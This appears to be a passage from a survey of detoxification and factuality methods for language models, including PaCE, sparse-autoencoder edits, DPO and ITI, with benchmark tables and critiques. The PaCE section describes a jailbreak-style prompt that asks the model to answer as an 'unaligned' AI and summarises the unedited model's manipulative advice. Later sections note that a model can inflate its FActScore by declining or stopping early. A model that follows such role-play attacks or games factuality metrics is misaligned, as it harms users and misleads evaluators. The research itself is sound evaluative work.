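Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the damage to the labelled data. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so the words that name them are more common in toxic text. Fine-tuning on the text not labelled toxic trains the model to forget the dialect along with the abuse, and a classifier trained on the same labels steers the text away from both. A concept direction computed from such data would have the same flaw, much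 like the directions that Karlekar and colleagues found to depend on the target group.

Welbl and colleagues found the same kind of damage in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed toxic web pages from the training data and trained the model from scratch on the rest, instead of fine-tuning it. They also tried PPLM and an output filter. The table shows the probability of toxicity.

| Method | After toxic prompts | After harmless prompts |
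|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest filter on training data | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The strictest training filter kept only 22% of the pages. Its result probably makes the filter look more effective than it is, because Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to select the pages and to score the output. They used a separate classifier for the output filter to avoid this problem.

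They then asked people to rate the texts. After strong detoxification, the raters often disagreed with the classifier's remaining high toxicity scores. Some of those scores were therefore wrong, and a method that lowers them further may only be fitting the classifier's errors. The detoxified models were also worse at producing text about marginalized groups, even positive text.

### Preference training and edited weights

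*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists results for GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts. PPO and Quark are forms of reinforcement learning. Variety here is the number of different word pairs in the output relative to its length.

| Method | Probability of toxicity | Variety | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.254 | 0.87 | 25.57 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | 0.360 | 0.84 | 31.21 |
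| PPO | 0.044 | 0.80 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.80 | 12.47 |
| DPO | 0.026 | 0.76 | 21.59 |

DPO had the lowest toxicity and the least variety. All three preference and reinforcement methods had lower perplexity than the original model, but their output was also less varied, so repetition may explain part of the drop in perplexity.

The row for fine-tuning on harmless text is suspicious because it suggests that this training made the model more toxic. Most rows cite an earlier paper, so the figures probably come from different set-ups, perhaps with different versions of the classifier. The gap between DPO and the original model is too large for such differences to explain, but they might explain the gap between DPO and Quark.

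Newer work on fine-tuning prepares the training text more carefully. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) uses DPO with a toxic sentence as the rejected answer and a rewritten version of it as the preferred one. If rewriting changes little except the abuse, the model should be less likely to learn to avoid the subject. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) fine-tunes four models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on detoxified texts that keep their original meaning. A filter would have deleted those texts and whatever they contained about minorities, so rewriting might avoid some of the harm found in 2021.

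*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* compares its activation edit with two earlier detoxification methods, and measures fluency by perplexity on Wikipedia articles. This shows how well an edited model predicts good prose written by people. But a model could do this well and still write badly after a toxic prompt, which is when a detoxifying edit is most active.

### PaCE on SafeEdit

Luo and colleagues tested PaCE on the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. PaCE decomposes an activation into named concepts and deletes the unwanted ones. SafeEdit's classifier gave each answer a safety score between 0 and 1, shown here as a percentage. The averages weight all nine categories equally.

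For the 7-billion-parameter model:

| | Unedited | Prompting | Subtraction | Projection | PaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political sensitivity | 17.6 | 82.5 | 50.9 | 50.7 | 69.6 |
| Pornography | 19.5 | 47.3 | 58.9 | 57.9 | 46.2 |
| Ethics and morality | 10.1 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 50.2 | 58.2 |
| Illegal activities | 7.8 | 65.2 | 53.9 | 47.5 | 75.3 |
| Mental harm | 11.3 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 67.0 | 94.2 |
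| Offensiveness | 17.2 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 50.1 | 62.3 |
| Physical harm | 22.6 | 72.0 | 60.7 | 74.9 | 80.8 |
| Privacy and property | 11.8 | 72.4 | 61.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Unfairness and bias | 17.2 | 56.1 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 88.3 |
| **Average safety** | 15.0 | 64.8 | 59.2 | 58.9 | 72.0 |
| N-gram fluency | 7.70 | 7.50 | 6.58 | 7.46 | 8.07 |
| Perplexity | 3.51 | 3.04 | 7.58 | 3.73 | 3.52 |
| MMLU | 43.4 | 15.4 | 29.0 | 34.1 | 37.1 |

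For the 13-billion-parameter model:

| | Unedited | Prompting | Subtraction | Projection | PaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political sensitivity | 8.0 | 35.8 | 76.6 | 51.1 | 93.7 |
| Pornography | 23.7 | 68.3 | 71.4 | 82.6 | 97.9 |
| Ethics and morality | 13.6 | 59.3 | 70.0 | 50.6 | 97.7 |
| Illegal activities | 19.8 | 52.5 | 64.3 | 72.4 | 94.9 |
| Mental harm | 18.3 | 73.5 | 87.2 | 52.3 | 98.9 |
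| Offensiveness | 21.6 | 23.4 | 66.9 | 58.0 | 96.6 |
| Physical harm | 13.6 | 78.0 | 47.4 | 51.4 | 99.3 |
| Privacy and property | 14.0 | 71.1 | 74.5 | 65.1 | 90.8 |
| Unfairness and bias | 16.7 | 66.5 | 71.1 | 75.5 | 98.9 |
| **Average safety** | 16.6 | 58.7 | 69.9 | 62.1 | 96.5 |
| N-gram fluency | 7.66 | 7.63 | 7.46 | 7.29 | 7.52 |
| Perplexity | 2.48 | 2.22 | 2.75 | 2.88 | 2.85 |
| MMLU | 54.9 | 52.1 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 54.1 |

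In the smaller model, PaCE had the highest score in six categories but the lowest on pornography. On political questions, it scored 13 points below a simple instruction. In the larger model, it had the highest score in every category and never scored below 90. Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger model has a more orderly activation space, but they don't test this.

A higher score can mean that the model gives harmless advice in place of harmful advice, as one example shows. An attack prompt contained a question about how to influence public opinion on political events, with instructions to answer once as an "aligned" AI and once as an "unaligned" one. Under the "unaligned" heading, the unedited model recommended emotional manipulation and echo chambers. With PaCE, the model kept the heading but advised the user to be balanced and avoid stereotypes. It didn't refuse or produce gibberish,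 but it also didn't play the unaligned role.

The language scores favour PaCE less clearly than the safety scores do. In the smaller model, PaCE's n-gram fluency was higher than the unedited model's, 8.07 against 7.70, but its answers were also longer, averaging about 376 tokens against 302, judging by the timing figures. In text without repetition, the extra length alone would raise the score by about 0.3. In the larger model, PaCE's small lead over subtraction, 7.52 against 7.46, could also come from longer answers.

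MMLU is more informative, because its questions contain nothing harmful to remove. PaCE lowered the smaller model's score by 6.3 points, compared with 14.4 for subtraction and 9.3 for projection. In the larger model, the losses were 0.8, 3.3 and 2.0 points respectively. PaCE reduced scores the least in both models, as the theory of text-dependent edits predicts. But the theory also predicts no loss on questions without unwanted concepts, so the loss in the smaller model suggests that PaCE often detected harm where there was none.

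### What the PaCE comparison leaves out

Neither table includes a model fine-tuned for this task. Both chat models already had general safety training, but that applies equally to every column. SafeEdit comes with thousands of training cases, so adding a LoRA or DPO model would have been straightforward. The results therefore can't show whether PaCE is better than fine-tuning, even though Luo and colleagues cite the resources fine-tuning requires as one reason for developing it.

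The test also covers only attacks that had worked. Luo and colleagues kept the prompts for which the unedited model's answer scored below 50%, which explains why the unedited averages are as low as 15.0 and 16.6. If an edit fixed half of the bad answers but also turned a tenth of the good ones bad, the test would show only the improvement. And if the model picks its tokens at random, running the unedited model again on the same prompts would probably raise its score, because some of the attacks would fail the second time.

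For the same reason, these scores aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' own results on SafeEdit.

The comparison is also uneven because subtraction and projection remove one concept, "harmful", while PaCE removes 50. Luo and colleagues argue that removing all 50 directions without a decomposition would push the activations too far from their normal range. This is a fair objection to subtracting 50 full-strength vectors, but a developer could instead subtract a weaker average of them, or project out only the few directions along which they vary most. Luo and colleagues also report each method at only one setting, so there are no trade-off curves to compare.

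### Where PaCE's gain comes from

The ablation study, which adds PaCE's components one at a time, partly makes up for this. It uses the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Dictionary | Concepts removed | Safety | N-gram fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few emotions | "disgust" | 50.2 | 7.26 |
| 10,000 concepts | "harmful" | 57.6 | 7.58 |
| 10,000 concepts | a cluster of 27, chosen by hand | 62.3 | 7.63 |
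| 10,000 concepts | the 10 that GPT-4 ranked highest | 65.1 | 7.70 |
| 10,000 concepts | the 50 that GPT-4 ranked highest | 76.5 | 8.07 |

The second row comes closest to a fair comparison because PaCE removes only "harmful" there, as the simpler methods do. Its safety score was 57.6, slightly below the averages for subtraction (59.2) and projection (58.9), so with one concept each, the decomposition made the model no safer than the simpler edits. Its n-gram fluency was higher, at 7.58 against 6.58 for subtraction and 7.46 for projection, so the decomposition may preserve fluency even when it doesn't improve removal.

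These comparisons are approximate because the ablation gives full PaCE a score of 76.5, while its scores in the nine categories average 72.0. The ablation may weight the categories by their number of prompts. If the ablation's scores are generally higher than the plain averages, PaCE with one concept looks slightly worse than the other two methods.

The largest single gain, 11.4 points, came from removing 50 concepts instead of 10. Most of PaCE's advantage on safety therefore seems to come from its long list of concepts. The decomposition could still be necessary to make such a long list usable, but testing that would require removing the same 50 concepts with another method.

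Sparsity itself appears to matter less. PaCE's usual elastic net averaged 72.0 for safety. A pure ridge penalty, which doesn't produce sparse solutions, averaged 68.9, compared with 66.5 for a pure L1 penalty. A mixture with 35% L1 scored 65.4, below both pure penalties, so differences of a few points may be noise. Sparsity might do more for fluency, which these figures don't measure.

Luo and colleagues also tried a faster method that adds one concept at a time up to a fixed limit. With a limit of 50 concepts per activation, it took 0.045 seconds and scored 63.1, and with a limit of 200, it took 0.749 seconds and scored 70.8. A larger dictionary also helped, though the 13-billion-parameter model improved little beyond about 9,000 concepts.

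Luo and colleagues also ran a test relevant to the harms found in 2021. They prompted the models about underrepresented groups and measured how often the sentiment of the responses was not negative. For prompts about gender, PaCE raised this from 51.5% to 66.2% in the smaller model and from 50.2% to 63.4% in the larger one. This is an improvement, but the test doesn't measure whether a model has become worse at understanding a minority dialect.

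### Sparse autoencoders: deletion and subtraction

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, tested dictionary-based removal more directly, using public SAEs for GPT-2 Small and the 2-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 2. To find toxic features, they fed a list of profane and insulting words through each SAE, noted which features were active on the most tokens, and discarded any whose descriptions didn't fit. This left three to eight features per layer.

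They then compared two kinds of edit. Deletion sets a toxic feature to 0. Subtraction, which they call steering, uses

$$h' = h - s\,m\,v$$

where $v$ is the feature's vector, $m$ is the highest value that the feature reached on the SAE's training data, and $s$ is an edit strength from 0.5 to 2.5. At $s = 1$, this removes as much of the feature as the most toxic text on record contained, even from a sentence with none. It is the same vector subtraction as in representation engineering, with a direction taken from the learned dictionary.

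The test used 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with one 20-token continuation each. Deletion lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. DPO did better in both models, and LM-Steer, another editing method, did better in Gemma.

Subtraction removed much more toxicity. In GPT-2, toxicity fell almost to 0 at strengths of 2 and above, lower than with DPO, LoRA, prompting or either of the two other editing methods. In Gemma, it fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5, and subtraction beat all the alternatives at strengths of 1.5 and above.

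GPT-2's result is of little use, however, because its text was no longer fluent. GPT-4o mini rated the fluency of 250 continuations and judged nearly all of them incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Gemma stayed about as fluent as before at almost every setting. Goyal and colleagues can't explain the difference, but they suggest that Gemma's larger size or its different type of SAE could be responsible. The same $s$ might also change GPT-2's activations more, relative to their length.

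Two gentler versions subtract the vector only if a toxic feature exceeds a tenth of its maximum. One edits the whole text, and the other edits only the tokens where the feature exceeds that threshold. Both kept GPT-2 much more fluent than constant subtraction did but removed less toxicity. In GPT-2, editing the whole text reduced toxicity by 0.05 to 0.12 more than editing single tokens. In Gemma, the better version depended on the layer, and both were nearly as effective as constant subtraction.

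The comparison has two weaknesses. For constant subtraction, Goyal and colleagues tried each feature and reported the one that removed the most toxicity, which favors their method if they chose it using the test prompts. They also compared the fluency of their edited models only with that of the original models, so we don't know whether DPO would have produced better text at the same toxicity.

Scores on standard tests of general ability barely changed in either model. Even at a strength of 2.5, the largest drop was about 6% for GPT-2, on yes-or-no reading questions, and about 2% for Gemma. But GPT-2 wrote almost nothing coherent at that strength, so stable scores on such tests are poor evidence that a model can still write. Goyal and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 kept its knowledge but had trouble choosing replacement words.

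This affects how much weight to give the results for *SCAR* (Sparse Conditioned Autoencoder), which adds a single trained module to an otherwise unchanged model. Its developers report that it can steer text towards or away from toxicity without lowering quality on standard benchmarks, but GPT-2 would have come close to passing the same quality test.

A newer experiment suggests that an edit doesn't have to act on every token. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) built one vector from the ten SAE features that best distinguished toxic prompts from harmless ones. They applied it to a random share of the tokens in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In Llama, editing half the tokens kept more than 95% of the toxicity reduction from editing all of them. In Gemma, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens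 edited.

Their example suggests that editing half the tokens is enough because it already removes the swear word, leaving almost no toxicity for further editing to remove. The unedited model continued a chat log with a profane remark about being depressed, which had a toxicity score of 0.17. When the edit was applied to either all or half of the tokens, the text ended with "im so tired of this" and scored about 0.0001.

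Eshraghi and colleagues also found that the best edit strength rises as the share of edited tokens falls. They measured this while injecting fear into text, so it may not hold for removing toxicity.

In some tests, the unedited model already does too well for the results to rank the methods. He and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 on 200 harmful requests, and it refused 94% of them before any editing. Their SAE edit, which also strengthens wanted features, raised this to 100%, compared with 99% for Contrastive Activation Addition, a difference of two requests.

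### Where the experiments agree

Toxicity is too broad for one dictionary entry. Deleting a single concept in PaCE, or a few SAE features in Gemma, left much of it in place. Goyal and colleagues also replaced Gemma's SAE of about 16,000 features with one of about 65,000. The larger SAE split toxicity among narrower features, and subtracting the best of them left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than with the smaller one. Subtracting a combination of all the toxic features reduced that gap to 0.01 without harming fluency. Removing toxicity with a more detailed dictionary therefore requires removing more entries, which fits the jump in PaCE's score between 10 concepts and 50.

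Stronger edits remove more toxicity but do more damage. This was true of GeDi in 2021 and of SAE vectors in GPT-2, and *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes the same trade-off in two methods that change the model's choice of tokens. The strength at which damage starts varies a great deal. Gemma, for example, tolerated strengths that ruined GPT-2.

Editing less of the text also tends to preserve fluency. Goyal and colleagues edit only where they detect toxicity, so precision may explain part of the benefit. But Eshraghi and colleagues edited randomly chosen tokens and still lost less fluency than with a full edit, so some of the benefit may come from changing fewer activations.

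The case for dictionaries over fine-tuning is weaker. When Goyal and colleagues tested both, DPO removed more toxicity than deleting features did. The SAE removed more than DPO only when they used it for subtraction. None of these experiments compares fine-tuning with deleting many concepts at equal fluency. The closest substitute is the toxicity comparison by Macocco and colleagues, who used a shared protocol and had no method of their own to promote there.

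## Faithfulness experiments by the methods' authors

Fabrication is a harder target than toxicity because it depends on whether a statement matches the facts, not on its topic or tone, as the "Pitcher of the Year" example showed. Editing the activations also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. In that case, the edit can at best make the model leave the statement out.

Faithfulness also has two meanings. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers use "hallucination" both for false statements and for statements that a given source doesn't support. If a summary gives a person's correct birthplace but the article it summarizes never mentions it, the summary is faithful to the world but not to the article. If the article gives the wrong birthplace, a summary that repeats it is faithful only to the article. Most experiments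 test faithfulness to the world, using Wikipedia or a web search as a proxy.

### Counting facts with FActScore

FActScore splits each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks every one against Wikipedia. For example, it would split "Mary I, the daughter of Henry VIII and Anne Boleyn, was queen of England and Ireland" into statements such as "Mary I was the daughter of Anne Boleyn".

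| Atomic fact | Does Wikipedia support it? |
|---|---|
| Mary I was the daughter of Henry VIII | Yes |
| Mary I was the daughter of Anne Boleyn | No, her mother was Catherine of Aragon |
| Mary I was queen of England | Yes |
| Mary I was queen of Ireland | Yes |

The answer scores 3/4, or 75%. It would score 100% without the mother's name, and so would "Mary I was queen of England" on its own, because the score measures only how much of what the model wrote is right. Every fact counts equally, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps this assumption.

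A model can also raise its score by declining to answer, because FActScore averages only over the prompts that the model answers. When Min and colleagues had people check ChatGPT's biographies, its score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. A model that wrote one biography at each of these accuracies would average 48%, but it could score 80% by declining to write about the obscure person. Stopping early also raises the score, since facts near the end of a biography are wrong more often.

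The original scoring penalizes answers with fewer than ten facts, but it doesn't penalize a model that cuts its biographies from 40 facts to 15. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of declined prompts along with the score.

### PaCE on biographies

Luo and colleagues tested PaCE on the two sets of people from FActScore, 183 "labelled" and 500 "unlabelled". The labels are human judgments of older models' biographies, so an automatic checker scored the new answers in both sets. Subtraction and projection removed the single concept "fabrication", while PaCE removed the 50 concepts that GPT-4 ranked as most relevant to hallucination. The prompting baseline listed those concepts as things to avoid. A plain request to state only what is certain might have worked better.

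The table shows the results for the labelled set. Multiplying the score by the number of facts gives the rough estimates of supported and unsupported facts per answer.

| Model and method | Score | Facts per answer | Supported | Unsupported | N-gram fluency | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no edit | 18.4 | 45.1 | 8 | 37 | 7.20 | 43.4 |
| 7B, prompting | 28.6 | 40.6 | 12 | 29 | 7.25 | 16.3 |
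| 7B, subtraction | 16.2 | 46.1 | 7 | 39 | 7.09 | 30.6 |
| 7B, projection | 21.9 | 49.7 | 11 | 39 | 7.21 | 34.1 |
| 7B, PaCE | 27.7 | 65.9 | 18 | 48 | 7.91 | 38.4 |
| 13B, no edit | 44.1 | 39.6 | 17 | 22 | 7.63 | 54.9 |
| 13B, prompting | 61.6 | 24.5 | 15 | 9 | 7.46 | 52.4 |
| 13B, subtraction | 24.5 | 49.2 | 12 | 37 | 6.92 | 50.9 |
| 13B, projection | 59.3 | 52.8 | 31 | 21 | 7.26 | 51.1 |
| 13B, PaCE | 64.8 | 53.0 | 34 | 19 | 7.48 | 53.1 |

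In the smaller model, prompting scored slightly higher than PaCE, but it reduced MMLU from 43.4 to 16.3, probably because the model refused questions or gave unusable answers, as in the detoxification test. In the larger model, prompting lowered MMLU by only 2.5 points and mainly made the model more cautious, so that it wrote far fewer facts. Most of the facts it dropped were unsupported.

PaCE didn't make either model more cautious. The smaller model's score rose because it wrote about 10 more supported facts per biography, even though it also wrote about 11 more unsupported ones. In the larger model, PaCE roughly doubled the number of supported facts and slightly reduced the number of unsupported ones. Projection did nearly as well on the larger model while removing only one concept. Subtraction made both models less accurate.

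It is unclear where the extra facts came from. Deleting concepts can't teach a model anything, so it may have learned these facts in training and left them out before, but the results for the unlabelled set raise doubts. With PaCE, the larger model scored 76.4 on those people and 64.8 on the labelled ones, whereas the unedited model scored about the same on both (41.8 and 44.1). Min and colleagues chose both sets in the same way, and with this many people, a gap of nearly 12 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The generation or scoring may have differed between the two runs.

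The comparison also has the flaws of the detoxification tests, with 50 concepts against one, a single setting per method and no fine-tuned model.

### Training a model to prefer accurate answers

Tian and colleagues used DPO to make 7-billion-parameter Llama models more accurate without human labels. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, an automatic method scored them, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair became the preferred one. The score was either FActScore or the model's own confidence. To measure confidence, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a Llama model answered it 20 times, and the researchers took the share of answers that matched the most common one.

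They compared both versions with Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which steers activations towards truth. The table shows the average numbers of correct and wrong facts per answer for Llama 2.

| Method | Biographies, correct | Biographies, wrong | Medical answers, correct | Medical answers, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
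| ITI | 18.5 | 5.8 | 11.0 | 4.1 |
| DPO with FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO with the model's confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

DPO with FActScore added correct facts and removed wrong ones in both tasks. Training on confidence made the model more cautious, removing wrong facts but also slightly reducing the number of correct ones. ITI was less consistent. On biographies, it added many correct facts and a few wrong ones to Llama 2's output, but removed facts of both kinds from Llama 1's.

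Training and testing with the same measure can reward a model for exploiting the measure's errors, so Tian and colleagues also hired people to check facts. By their count, DPO with FActScore raised the accuracy of Llama 1's biographies from 58% to 85%, so the gain was real. But GPT-4 judged the answers less conversational than before for 31 of 40 questions, and some biographies presented accurate facts without a natural chronological order. An n-gram score would hardly detect such a problem.

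Whether DPO makes a model more accurate depends on the source of the preferred answers. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 access to retrieved documents, which made its biographies more accurate. They then used DPO to train the plain model to prefer those biographies to its own. Wrong facts rose from 22.0 to 34.9 per biography, and correct ones fell from 14.4 to 12.7. When both answers in each pair came from the plain model, wrong facts fell to 20.7 and correct ones rose to 15.4.

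The likely reason is that the retrieved documents contained facts the model had never learned, so training taught it to state things it had no basis for. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) supports this explanation. Training on questions about facts a model had learned well made it more accurate, while training on poorly learned facts led to wrong answers it could otherwise have avoided. Training on better answers written by hand can therefore make a model less accurate.

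Lin and colleagues also measured how training for accuracy affects helpfulness, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. After ordinary preference training, the model gave 24.6 correct and 35.0 wrong facts per biography. When they trained only for accuracy, it gave 19.8 correct and 23.9 wrong, its biographies were 22% shorter, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to general requests only 40.8% of the time. Their combined method trains for helpfulness on all requests and for accuracy only on those that call for facts. The resulting model gave 25.9 correct and 28.5 wrong facts, and GPT-4 preferred its answers 51.2% of the time. Part of the improvement came from writing less about obscure people, whose biographies had been long and mostly wrong after ordinary training.

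#### Newer training methods

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to make a model's answers more accurate without losing detail or relevance. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to reason before answering and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. They checked each claim automatically using Google searches and had GPT-4o compare the answers with those of the original model.

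| Training | Accuracy of facts | Supported facts per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO made the answers much more accurate and slightly more detailed, but GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers. Reinforcement learning achieved the same accuracy without this drop in preference. It also cut unsupported facts from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer while increasing the amount of true information.

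The reward explains much of the difference. For an answer with $T$ claims, of which the checker supports $F$, Chen and colleagues use

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu\, q$$

where $q$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The 1 in the first denominator keeps very short answers from scoring well, since one correct fact earns 0.5 and ten earn 0.91. The second term rewards detail directly, and the last rewards relevance.

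The main model used $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$. With a small reward for detail and none for relevance, accuracy rose to 74.5% and supported facts to 38.3, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", one early model said he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law, so the answer would score very well if judged only by fact counts.

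Chen and colleagues evaluated these results with automatic judges and no human check. Their fact-checker used 32 Nvidia H100 processors and the training used another 40, far more than a typical detoxification run needs. The low prices for fine-tuning don't apply when the reward requires live web searches.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) presents a less resource-intensive method that keeps DPO but corrects the preference labels before training. Annotators often prefer a fluent, confident answer even when it is wrong, so the method uses true-or-false labels to reverse those preferences.

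### Steering activations towards truth

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, edited attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. They recorded each head's activations for true and false answers and trained a linear classifier on them. Most heads did little better than chance, but the best one separated true from false with 83.3% accuracy. ITI edits only the most accurate heads:

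$$a' = a + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $a$ is the head's activation, $\theta$ the direction from false to true, $\sigma$ the spread of activations along it and $\alpha$ the edit strength. Adding a vector that points from false to true is the same as subtracting one that points from true to false, so this is concept removal by vector subtraction.

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what scholars once believed about the shape of the Earth. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, ITI raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% using only a few hundred examples. But success on falsehoods that many people repeat doesn't imply success on invented details, such as a made-up date in a biography.

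A model that always answered "I have no comment" would score 100% for truthfulness on this test, so researchers combine truthfulness with informativeness, the share of answers that tell the user something. Li and colleagues found that stronger edits made answers more truthful but less helpful, and they let the user choose the strength.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, repeated the test on six newer models. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, ITI raised truthfulness from 94% to 96% but reduced informativeness from 63% to 55%, so the combined score fell. By the paper's count, refusals also fell, from 36.5% to 30.6% of answers, so the additional uninformative answers must have been of some other kind, although Wang and colleagues blame refusals. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, ITI made many more answers informative and raised the combined score from 0.59 to 0.77.

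Their own method groups the true and false activations of each head into clusters and pairs them up, which gives several directions instead of one. During generation it uses the direction that best matches the current activation. The combined score rose by an average of 34%, compared with 16% for ITI and 11% for Contrastive Activation Addition. Much of that gain comes from the smallest model, whose score doubled. Without that model, the average gain is about 20%.

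Most of the improvement was in informativeness rather than truthfulness. Averaged over the six models, the share of informative answers rose from 73% to 85%, while the share of truthful ones rose only from 87% to 90%. The edit mainly got the models to answer questions they had been evading.

Other successors change how or when the edit applies. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) argues that ITI's fixed strength can spoil already correct answers, so it adapts the strength to each answer. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports a 17% increase in the combined score for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with more than 96% of answers still informative. *LinEAS* (2025) reports gains of up to about 5% and 7% on the two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA. Choosing the right option from a list is easier than writing a true answer,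 so those gains are little evidence of how truthful generated text would be.

All this work relies on the assumption that a direction which detects falsehood also controls it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested that assumption by steering seven models along the directions their hallucination detectors used, and found that this did not correct the hallucinations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that most directions learned from a single kind of statement made the model more truthful on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, but a general truth direction made it less truthful. The general direction apparently mixed factual accuracy with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. A single toxicity direction similarly covered too little or the wrong things, but with truthfulness a developer can't list the missing concepts by reading the text.

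### Dictionary features and supplied documents

Attempts to improve truthfulness with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have had poor results so far, though an SAE might allow more precise control than a single direction. Wang, Li and colleagues tried concept injection: they chose features that public descriptions linked to truth and added their vectors to the activations of three models. The combined TruthfulQA score fell in all three, by an average of 16%. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, truthful answers rose from 85% to 91% while informative ones fell from 73% to 64%, so the feature seems to have made that model more cautious. The experiment didn't test deleting features that represent invention, which could work differently.

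Faithfulness to a document looks like a better target for a dictionary. The source is in the model's context, so the model's activations could reflect whether a statement draws on the source or on something else. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this idea to systems that retrieve passages and answer from them. It keeps the language model frozen, encodes the activations of a finished answer with an SAE, and looks for features that indicate whether the passages support the answer.

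This method detects unsupported statements, so a developer could use it to discard an answer or ask for a new one. To test removal, researchers would have to set the features that indicate unsupported statements to 0 during generation, then count both the unsupported statements that disappear and the supported ones that remain. Otherwise, an edit that makes the model quote a single sentence from the passage would look like a success.

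Fine-tuning needs only a way to rank answers, not such features. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) trains models with DPO on pairs of summaries, using several automatic measures of consistency to choose the better summary in each pair. Checking a summary against one article is easier than fact-checking a biography, so preference data should be cheaper to collect. A model can still take the same shortcut, though, because a summary that copies a single sentence from the article is consistent with it.

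## Independent comparisons under a shared protocol

A shared protocol tests every method on the same models and prompts, with the same judge, which limits the advantage developers have when they test their own method. The most useful such comparison comes from Macocco and colleagues, who tested both adding and removing concepts. Four of the six researchers had helped develop Linear AcT, one of the steering methods tested, so the comparison isn't completely independent. But they concluded that a rival steering method had the best balance of effectiveness and fluency, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the results.

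### Adding carrots and removing abuse

Macocco and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3, which has 3 billion. They tested the base version of each model, which continues text, and the instruction-tuned version, which has been further trained to carry out requests.

On every model, the comparison covered prompting, LoRA and three ways of editing activations. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) and Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) each add a fixed vector. Linear AcT fits a linear map that moves the whole distribution of unwanted activations towards the wanted one, so it can rescale activations as well as shift them.

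The injection test used 60 concepts, such as carrot, golf and kidney, with 400 sentences about each written by another model. LoRA fine-tuned the model on those sentences, while the steering methods contrasted them with sentences about other concepts. The baseline prompt described the model as, for example, a chatbot specialising in carrots. For each concept and method, the model then wrote 1,000 continuations of vague requests such as "Tell a myth", and a judge model scored them from 0 to 2.

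For toxicity removal, the steering methods used 356 highly toxic texts and 379 harmless ones, all from RealToxicityPrompts. LoRA needed examples of how to respond to provocation, so its training data was 455 texts that begin abusively and continue harmlessly. The test prompts came from a separate collection, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, designed to provoke toxic answers.

In base models, steering could inject a concept, but the text became much less fluent and often ignored the request, partly because the models kept repeating the concept. Of the three steering methods, CAA had the best balance. Prompting and LoRA produced text that was more relevant to the concept and more fluent than any of the three.

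For removal, the order reversed. All three steering methods removed more toxicity than prompting or LoRA did, often significantly more.

### How far the removal result reaches

The study's fluency scores are averages over the injection texts, so they don't show how well the detoxified models wrote. Steering made models repetitive when it injected concepts. If it also did so when removing toxicity, some of its advantage at removal could come from broken text, which passes a removal test if it contains no abuse. The judge also often failed to score instruction following in the toxicity test because its own safety training interfered.

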